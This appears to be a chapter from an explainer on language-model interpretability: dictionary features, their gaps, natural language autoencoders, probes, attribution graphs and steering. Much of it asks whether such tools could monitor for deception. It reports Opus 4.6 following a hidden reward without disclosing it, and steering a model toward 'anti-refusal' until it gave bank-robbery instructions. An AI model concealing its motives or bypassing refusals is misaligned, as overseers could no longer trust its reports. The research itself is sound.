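Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They sampled about 1,000 activations of each and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the feature's label. The text nearly always matched when the activation was strong, but less well when it was weak, and the bridge feature was slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the results show how specific a feature can be, but may not be typical. In a separate comparison, randomly chosen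 features were significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the feature can't be used to find the test cases. Suppose a concept comes up in one passage in 100,000. A rater can check specificity by reading 1,000 passages on which the feature was active. But to find 1,000 passages that contain the concept, without using the feature, the rater would have to read about 100 million. A language model could write the passages instead, but it would tend to write obvious examples, and Templeton and colleagues saw no unbiased way to generate them. The label may also be broader than the feature. If a feature labelled "bridges" represents only suspension bridges and doesn't activate on a stone bridge, the fault is in the label.

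"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports one basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature was the most active feature in every language tested. That is encouraging for a famous landmark with its own name, but for deception there is no comparable sentence that everyone agrees is about it.

The automatic scores don't fill this gap. If the inactive passages are a random sample, a rare concept will hardly ever appear among them, so a feature's score barely drops even if it misses half the occurrences of its concept. Features are known to miss cases through absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a narrower one activates in its place.

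The cases a feature misses matter more for monitoring than for debugging. An engineer investigating a particular bad output can learn something from a feature that activated on it, even if the feature fails to activate on other relevant text. But if a deception feature activated only on deception in novels, it would have high specificity, yet a monitor built on it would miss every lie the model told to a user.

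### What dictionaries leave out

A reconstruction that explains 65% of the variance may still omit information the model uses. One test is to replace the activation vectors with their reconstructions while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 and compared the drop in performance with the drop from setting the vectors to zero. By this measure, a dictionary of 768 entries recovered 91.5% of the model's performance and one of 98,304 entries recovered 98%.

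Those percentages are flattering because the baseline is wiping out a whole layer's activations, which harms a model about as much as anything can. Compared with replacing each vector by the average one, the smallest dictionary recovers 87.6% and the largest 97%. Returns also diminish with size, since the largest dictionary has 128 times as many entries as the smallest but slightly under half the squared error.

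A small dictionary makes errors partly because it lacks some concepts entirely. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, a method they call stitching. If an added entry improves the reconstruction, it must carry information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 entries had nothing like it. Of the 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

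### Splitting and combining

Larger dictionaries also divide the features of smaller ones into more specific features, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest Claude dictionary, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest.

Leask and colleagues found that large dictionaries combine features as well as split them, so enlarging a dictionary may not produce the smallest meaningful pieces. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries to see whether those directions were built from simpler ones, and many were. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

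The researchers checked whether such breakdowns made sense by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asking which of five entries they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions.

The worked example shows why this happens. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations like "blue square". Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but saw nothing to suggest that more entries would solve the problem.

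### Different runs, different features

A sparse autoencoder's weights start as random numbers. If the features it finds were simply there in the model, the choice of starting weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text, in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. An entry counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

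Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their entries, while two with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries increased the share of entries with a match only slowly. With nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched entries have poor descriptions, but some are clear. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other run was a vague entry for characters inside longer words. A researcher who fails to find a feature in one dictionary has therefore learned little, because another run with different random numbers might have included it.

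### What defenders say

How much runs disagree depends on the settings. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that runs shared more than 90% of their features. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and the older kind of penalty, and Paulo and Belrose confirm that both increase the overlap, as does longer training. But people prefer other settings because the older penalty causes shrinkage and small dictionaries leave more out.

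A gap in a dictionary is also less serious if other features together represent the missing concept. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. That seems right for reconstruction, but it doesn't help someone searching for a feature by name, because a search for "New York City" would find nothing.

Better training may fix some of the flaws. The Gemma 3 dictionaries use Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, in which the first entries of a dictionary must also work as a smaller dictionary on their own. This training favors keeping general features as the dictionary grows. Google DeepMind claims on its *Gemma Scope* page that the method helps find more useful concepts and resolve flaws. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues are more cautious. They list whether Matryoshka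 training solves feature splitting as an open problem, and add that the field has no agreed measure of a good sparse autoencoder.

The most persuasive reply is to stop claiming that the features form a true list, much as Williams and colleagues proposed. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call the features a pragmatically useful way of dividing up activation space. This is a good defence of using sparse autoencoders to come up with hypotheses about a fault, which an engineer can then test by other means. It does not support the hope of Elhage and colleagues that a complete list would help rule out deception.

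### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA also compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English, and there is no dictionary.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the vector itself inserted where one token would normally go, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and outputs a vector. If h is the original vector and h′ the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce

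L = ‖h − h′‖²

The reconstructor learns this by comparing its output with the correct answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that led to better reconstructions. A penalty also keeps its writing from drifting too far from normal text.

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to read a passage that stopped partway and describe what a language model "must be thinking about" at that point. This training brought the variance explained to 30–40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 60–80%.

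The explanations also became more informative as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and scores on all five rose during training. Some gains were small (on one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%). A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on these tasks too, so the results show that training improves an NLA, but not that NLAs are better than other methods.

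The two models might also have developed a private code that carried information in word choice or the order of points. The researchers checked by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Why fluent text is not proof

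NLA explanations contain many false statements about the text the model was processing, and the rate stayed roughly flat through training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage never mentions. When an explanation is wrong, it usually has the right theme but an invented detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims were more accurate than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They look for repeated themes in the explanations and give little weight to single details.

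These rules are sensible, but the researchers could derive them only because anyone can check a claim about the text against the text. Detecting deception depends on claims that the model suspects a test or intends to mislead its user. There is no such check for those claims, so the rules may or may not apply to them.

The verbalizer might describe things that the vector doesn't contain. It is a capable language model trained on another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking. Given a vector that encodes a tense conversation about a broken promise, it could produce a plausible account of a plan to deceive, because such accounts are common in its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that they can't tell which part of a vector led to which part of an explanation. People can also misread a dictionary feature, but its activation comes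 from a short calculation that anyone can repeat.

The researchers found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the NLA's explanations, which is some evidence that the explanations are right. The agreement was hard to measure precisely because the explanations were often more specific than the features. NLAs are also too slow for routine monitoring, since they generate about 500 tokens to explain each activation vector. Running one on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

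Better evidence comes from editing an explanation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one couplet that Opus 4.6 was going to end with "rabbit", the NLA's explanation mentioned rabbits before the second line had begun. The researchers changed rabbits to mice in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time, and it could have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely.

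A second experiment avoids that objection. The system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the explanation to say that even numbers would be penalised. The resulting change to the activations made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not name any number. This is fairly good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. But the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the original preference for even numbers did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

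## A survey of features found, from single letters to historical facts

Features are easiest to check when they correspond to facts that can be looked up, such as whether a word starts with S, whether a character belongs to the Arabic script or when a historical figure died. Researchers can then compare a feature's activity with the correct answer case by case. Most of the closely studied features are of this kind.

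### Letters

A language model receives text as numbered tokens rather than letters. The word "short" is usually a single token, and the vector the model looks up for it has no separate entries for S, H, O, R and T. A model that can spell must have learned spelling indirectly, from clues in its training text such as alphabetical lists and words spelled out letter by letter.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used spelling to test sparse autoencoders. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and saved the activation vector at the new word's token. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a probe on these vectors, then searched the dictionaries of public sparse autoencoders for the entry whose encoder weights best matched the probe. One entry, or at most a few, clearly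 stood out for each letter.

Entry 6510, in a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for layer 3, appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. But the entry was inactive on "short", even though a probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Entry 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active instead.

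Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption". The direction of entry 1085 contains a little of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for entry 6510, but it activates about five times as strongly as entry 6510, so the two contribute about the same amount of the S direction. Setting entry 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other entry to zero. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers first removed the S component from the entry's direction.

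This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined entry than for two separate ones, as in the "blue square" example. The word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can use the combined entry and leave the general one inactive without losing information. In a toy dataset with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another.

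Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the dictionaries matched the probes. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases where the main entries were completely inactive and one other entry clearly took their place. Absorption remains a standard test for new designs. *Tree SAE* (2026) reuses the first-letter task, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts.

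A general deception feature could have the same kind of gap. For example, it might be inactive on a forged invoice because a narrower feature for invoice fraud had absorbed it.

### Counting characters

Tokens also hide how long words are. This matters in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings, where a model has to predict line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should predict a line break, and it does so with a probability of 0.79.

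The researchers first trained probes but made little progress, because the probes were meant to read quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They then used an attribution graph, which maps how features contributed to one another and to the output on a single prompt. The features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers at once. Two of the features active near the end of the line seemed to respond to its length, one at about 35–55 characters and the other at about 45–65.

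To check this, the team rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged each feature's activation at every character count. Ten features rose and fell smoothly, each over its own range of counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two of these features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either feature alone.

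The average activation vectors for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A straight line would have to be very long to keep so many neighbouring counts apart. The curve also makes two counts easier to compare. Some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in effect rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width. The two match when the line is nearly full.

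A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation. However, the model represents the count on a curve, which the probe's high score does not reveal. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count gave better evidence, because it changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing that part made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break came next.

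Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to cause an error. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but they can also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. The team tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters. This work is close to the debugging described earlier, since it connects an error to an internal cause and identifies other inputs that trigger it, but it doesn't include a repair.

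Michaud and colleagues had worried that larger dictionaries would use more and more entries on curved features. The study also gives some reassurance on this point, because dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, with some splitting by line width.

Gurnee and colleagues could not tell what the features did by reading the passages that activated them, because dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar position features in open models and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting, so someone searching a dictionary by label would probably overlook them.

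### Scripts, words and grammar

The one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied has a feature for Arabic script. Its activity is easy to check against the text because computers assign Arabic characters their own range of codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature was less sensitive to Arabic script than specific to it. In some passages it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature was active instead.

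Another feature responds to DNA sequences, written as long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The researchers compared its activity with a simple rule for recognising such strings and found a correlation of 0.8. When the two disagreed, the rule was usually wrong, because it missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation. A mismatch may therefore come from an error in the rule used to check a feature rather than in the feature itself.

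The researchers also tested whether the model used the Arabic feature by setting it to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They then trained a second model from different random starting weights and found close counterparts of both features, with activations correlated at 0.91 for Arabic and 0.92 for DNA. Both features are evidently robust, although Paulo and Belrose later found that many features do not recur even between dictionaries for the same model.

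Clear cases of grammatical features are harder to find in this model. Many of its features respond to a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical writing or "<" in HTML. One dictionary had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the". These uses of "the" belong to one grammatical category, but distinguishing them can help a model predict the next word, because different words follow "the" in a proof than in a recipe.

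Code provides a better example of a feature that depends on structure. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. They tested it on short programs containing a function called "bar". The feature was active on "bar" when the program defined it as addition, but not when it defined it as multiplication. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the addition. The token was the same each time, so the feature must depend on what the name refers to in that program.

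### Things, places and people

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best-known feature for a particular thing. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, even though Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text. The feature is therefore not limited to the English phrase.

When the feature is only weakly active, the text may concern other tourist attractions, similar bridges or other monuments. The researchers suggest that the model may use a feature's strength to represent its confidence, or that the feature may respond a little to related ideas. The autoencoder may also have found slightly the wrong direction, or overlapping features may be interfering. Setting weak activations to zero can make a feature more specific without adding much reconstruction error. A monitor could do the same, but it would then miss cases where the concept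 was present but the activation was weak.

Features with similar directions also tend to represent related things. The closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

Claude 3 Sonnet also has features for famous people, including Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart. Each feature activates on descriptions of the person and on relevant historical background.

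### Reading dates and places from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models encode when people lived and where places are. They ran the names of 37,539 historical figures through each model, saved the activation vector at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict the year of death. They did the same for the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places. On names left out of the probes' training, the probes for the largest model had an R² of 0.84 for death years and 0.91 for places. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

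Those scores still allow large errors, because the figures died over a span of 3,000 years. If the death years have a standard deviation of 500 years, an R² of 0.84 gives a typical error of √0.16 × 500, or 200 years. An error of that size is small enough to separate Cleopatra from Carl Sagan but too large to date an event such as a treaty.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. A model might have a separate feature for each country and no representation of geography. The probe could then learn a latitude for each country and still produce a decent map. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured error as the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the true location, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction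 relative to the others but in the wrong position. For historical figures, leaving out whole centuries raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. The researchers considered this only weak evidence against the objection.

Barenholtz (2026) makes a stronger case for it in *World Properties without World Models*. He replaced the activation vectors with static word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other, and averaged them over each name, so no language model processed the names. Probes trained on these averages still reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for places and 0.42–0.57 for death years. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people who share a name, did as well as Llama 2 7B on death years. The language models did better mainly at assigning people to the right century and places to the right country. Every method was poor at ordering people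 within a century or places within a country.

I think the best reading of the 2023 result is that the activations contain rough dates and locations, but that a successful probe is not evidence of an internal timeline or map. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) supports this reading. It trained probes to detect whether a person was alive or dead in a given year, and found no reliable representation of the year of death in Llama.

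Interventions are harder to explain by word statistics, and Barenholtz leaves them outside his argument. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set the neuron to different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. They tried this on only one song, one film and one book, so the evidence is only suggestive.

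More recent studies look at how models represent years. *The Other Mind* (2025) compared ten models and found that early layers represent a year by its numerical size, while deeper layers also represent its distance from a reference time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used prompts such as "In 1500, there", where the year determines the tense of the next verb. It found a small set of directions in which swapping one year's values for another's changed the tense. But the swap also worked when the replacement values came from a four-digit number that was not a date, with over 90% accuracy in early layers. "Year" is therefore too narrow a name for this feature, which covers any number that looks like a year.

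Chronological order can also be read from a model's outputs. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used embeddings, the vectors that some commercial models return as a summary of a text. They subtracted the embeddings of early presidential speeches from those of late ones and ranked the remaining speeches along the resulting direction. The ranking matched their dates fairly well without a trained probe. Barenholtz's objection applies here too, since speeches from the same years discuss the same events.

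Much of models' apparent sense of space may also come from place names. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models coordinates within a city, without place names, and grouped the resulting activations. In models without special training, the groups formed only weak horizontal and vertical bands, probably because the digits themselves change steadily from north to south and east to west.

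### Why a fact is not a feature

A model has stored the fact that Carl Sagan died in 1996 if its computation makes "1996" likely when a text about Sagan calls for the year he died. Neither a feature for Sagan nor a feature for 1996 contains this fact. The first might be active on a discussion of his television series, and the second on a report about the Atlanta Olympics. The two being active together isn't enough to represent the fact either, since both might be active on the false statement that Sagan was born in 1996.

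Feature activations exist only while a model is processing text, so the lasting association has to be stored in the weights. In the simplest case, an MLP neuron would have incoming weights that match the direction for Sagan and outgoing weights that point along a direction for "died in 1996". The neuron would then add the second direction to the residual stream whenever the first was present. Because of superposition, a real model probably spreads each association over many neurons and uses each neuron for many associations.

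Gurnee and Tegmark summarise earlier research by Kevin Meng, Mor Geva and their colleagues, which found that MLPs in the early and middle layers add information about a subject, usually at the last token of its name. Gurnee and Tegmark's own results fit this account, because their probes improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, it may have failed to recognise the treaty, its weights may link the treaty to the wrong year, or it may have retrieved the right year and then output another. Features can help an engineer spot a treaty that the model failed to recognise, or a correct year that it retrieved but did not output. But a list of features does not include the links between them, so the engineer also has to trace how one feature affects another. Some answers require several links. Naming the capital of the state that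 contains Dallas, for example, requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

### What chosen examples can establish

The main examples, with the ways researchers found and checked them, are as follows.

| Feature | Model | How found | Main checks | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | Gemma 2 2B | Dictionary entry closest to a probe | Known spellings; removal | Inactive on "short" |
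| Characters in the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graph, then averages at each count | Swapping in other counts | Disrupted by "@@" |
| Arabic script | One-layer transformer | Most active entry on Arabic text | Character codes; removal; second model | Inactive on some uses of "al-" |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet | Dictionary entry, named from its top passages | Rated passages; other languages; images | Weakly active on other landmarks |
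| Year of death | Llama 2 | Probe | New names; left-out centuries | Word statistics recover much of it |

A single well-checked example proves that such features exist. More examples do not show how common they are, because researchers chose most of these cases for being easy to test. Bricken and colleagues call their detailed examples cherry-picked. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the counting mechanism may be so clear because the model is good at the task. If so, the features behind things a model does badly, which an engineer would need for debugging, may be messier.

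To estimate how many features are interpretable, Bricken and colleagues had one team member rate a random sample of features and neurons from the one-layer model without knowing which were which. The rater considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not guess what the neuron represented. These results come from one person's ratings of 162 features and neurons in a very small model, and the team had excluded those that were never or almost never active.

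The team also checked whether these features merely reflected patterns in the text. They shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of its entries responded to single words, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Training had therefore given the original model structure that did not come from the text alone.

Even a perfect random sample of a dictionary cannot show that the dictionary is complete, because the sample contains only features that the autoencoder found. To find what is missing, researchers need an independent list to compare with the dictionary, as they had for the London boroughs. Nobody has such a list for the ways a model might deceive someone.

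## Intervention: what activates a feature and what it changes

A feature can match the text closely and still have no effect on the output. Suppose a layer's activations predict very accurately whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer might represent another concept that produces these activations and also causes the refusal by a separate route. That concept could be the mention of a weapon, for example. Changing the later activations would then not affect the refusal. To rule this out, researchers have to change those activations and check whether the model still refuses.

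Strong activity is not a reliable sign of influence either. Templeton and colleagues removed features from Claude 3 Sonnet one at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. An estimate of a feature's contribution to the output predicted the effect of removing it much better than the feature's activity did. Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt highlight this result in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*.

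### Four ways to change a feature

The earlier toy example had an activation vector of (3, 4, 1) and a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose activation was 5. A second feature with the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) has an activation of 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so it is inactive. The four common interventions do the following.

| Intervention | Effect on activations | New vector |
|---|---|---|
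| Adding twice the first direction | First rises from 5 to 7 | (4.2, 5.6, 1) |
| Clamping the first feature to 10 | First becomes 10, whatever it was before | (6, 8, 1) |
| Removing the first feature | First becomes 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Swapping the two features | First becomes 0, second becomes 5 | (4, −3, 1) |

The remaining layers then run as usual on the new vector. Adding a direction moves every vector by the same amount, while clamping moves each one as far as needed to reach the chosen value. Swapping is harder when the two directions overlap. Researchers first solve for the amounts of the two directions that together best fit the vector, then exchange those amounts and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

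Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest activation seen in ordinary text. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet usually replied that it had none, but with the feature clamped it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. In a milder case, they clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

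Both features evidently influence the output in a way that fits their labels. But the model never produces activations this high by itself, so neither experiment shows what the features do at normal strength.

### How to build an attribution graph

Steering a feature shows what it affects but not what activated it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to trace both in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

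They began by training a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs rather than its own input. Theirs had 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, they recorded the differences between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, and added these differences to the graph as error nodes. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and held them fixed. With these additions, the substitute reproduces the original model's computation on that prompt.

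Once attention is fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the link between them. If a feature for Dallas has an activation of 5 and its link to a feature for Texas has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. The researchers then delete the nodes and arrows that have little effect on the output, and manually group features with similar meanings.

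An error node can influence the answer, but nobody can say what it represents or what produced it. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph explains little. The graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attended where they did. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", one crucial step changed where the heads attended, so that step didn't appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

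### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the features that promote naming a capital then activate features that promote the word "Austin".

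The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph's account on the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

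To find features that could replace the Texas ones, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps needed stronger activation when the replacement was not a U.S. state.

This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside it, so Texas was not the only route to the answer. An engineer could use the same method on a wrong answer to see whether the model had the wrong state or the wrong capital. Later case reports apply it to answers that a model invented.

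### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it". They expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", several words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model replaced "like" with a word that led towards "habit". They also tried replacing the planned words with "green" at each token in turn, but the ending changed only when they did this at the line break.

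The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time, often rewriting the whole line to fit. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The dictionary may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

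### Using a feature on a different task

If a feature has the meaning researchers give it, it should have the same effect on tasks they did not use to find it. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that was active in sums such as 36 + 59, where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

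They also took features for synonyms from an English prompt and used them to replace the features for opposites in English, French and Chinese prompts. In each language, the model gave a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, so the features evidently work across languages. But they activated the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and the swap took effect only at about four times or more, well above the strength in normal use.

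### Steering without a dictionary

When a sparse autoencoder has no entry for the concept someone wants to steer, researchers can start from labelled prompts, as they do for a probe. The simplest method in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) averages the activation vectors of prompts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for prompts that don't, and uses the difference as the steering direction.

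Recursive feature machines take more steps. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, first fit a predictor that classifies an activation vector by its similarity to labelled ones. For each labelled example, they work out which small changes to the vector would alter the prediction most. Averaging these over all the examples gives a matrix M that records which directions matter. They then measure the distance between two vectors x and z as

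√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))

so that differences in those directions count for more, fit the predictor again and repeat. The most influential direction in the final matrix becomes the concept's direction. They find one for each layer and steer by adding a multiple of it at every layer and every token. The right multiple varies between concepts and between models.

In 2026, the team published a larger test in *Science*. The MIT News article *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that they looked for 512 concepts, divided into fears, experts, moods, preferred locations and personas. To find "conspiracy theorist", they used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. A model steered in this direction explained the origin of the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth in the tone of a conspiracy theorist. Steering towards "anti-refusal"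 led a model to give instructions for robbing a bank.

The method works for an impressive range of concepts and needs few examples. But because the researchers steer the model at every layer and every token, we can learn little from a successful result about where the model uses the concept. The result also doesn't show that the model relies on this direction when nobody is steering it.

### Features for reasoning

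Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often with phrases people use when they think aloud. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for dictionary features that were active around these phrases. They read the passages that activated the features and kept the features that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Strengthening these features raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. The researchers also give evidence that only models with reasoning capabilities have these features.

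This gain is small given that the text is a fifth longer. Since extra reasoning can itself improve answers, the features may mainly make the model reason for longer. One could test this by lengthening the reasoning by the same amount in some other way and checking whether the scores rise as much.

### Representations a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, examines which internal representations a model can report and reason with. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

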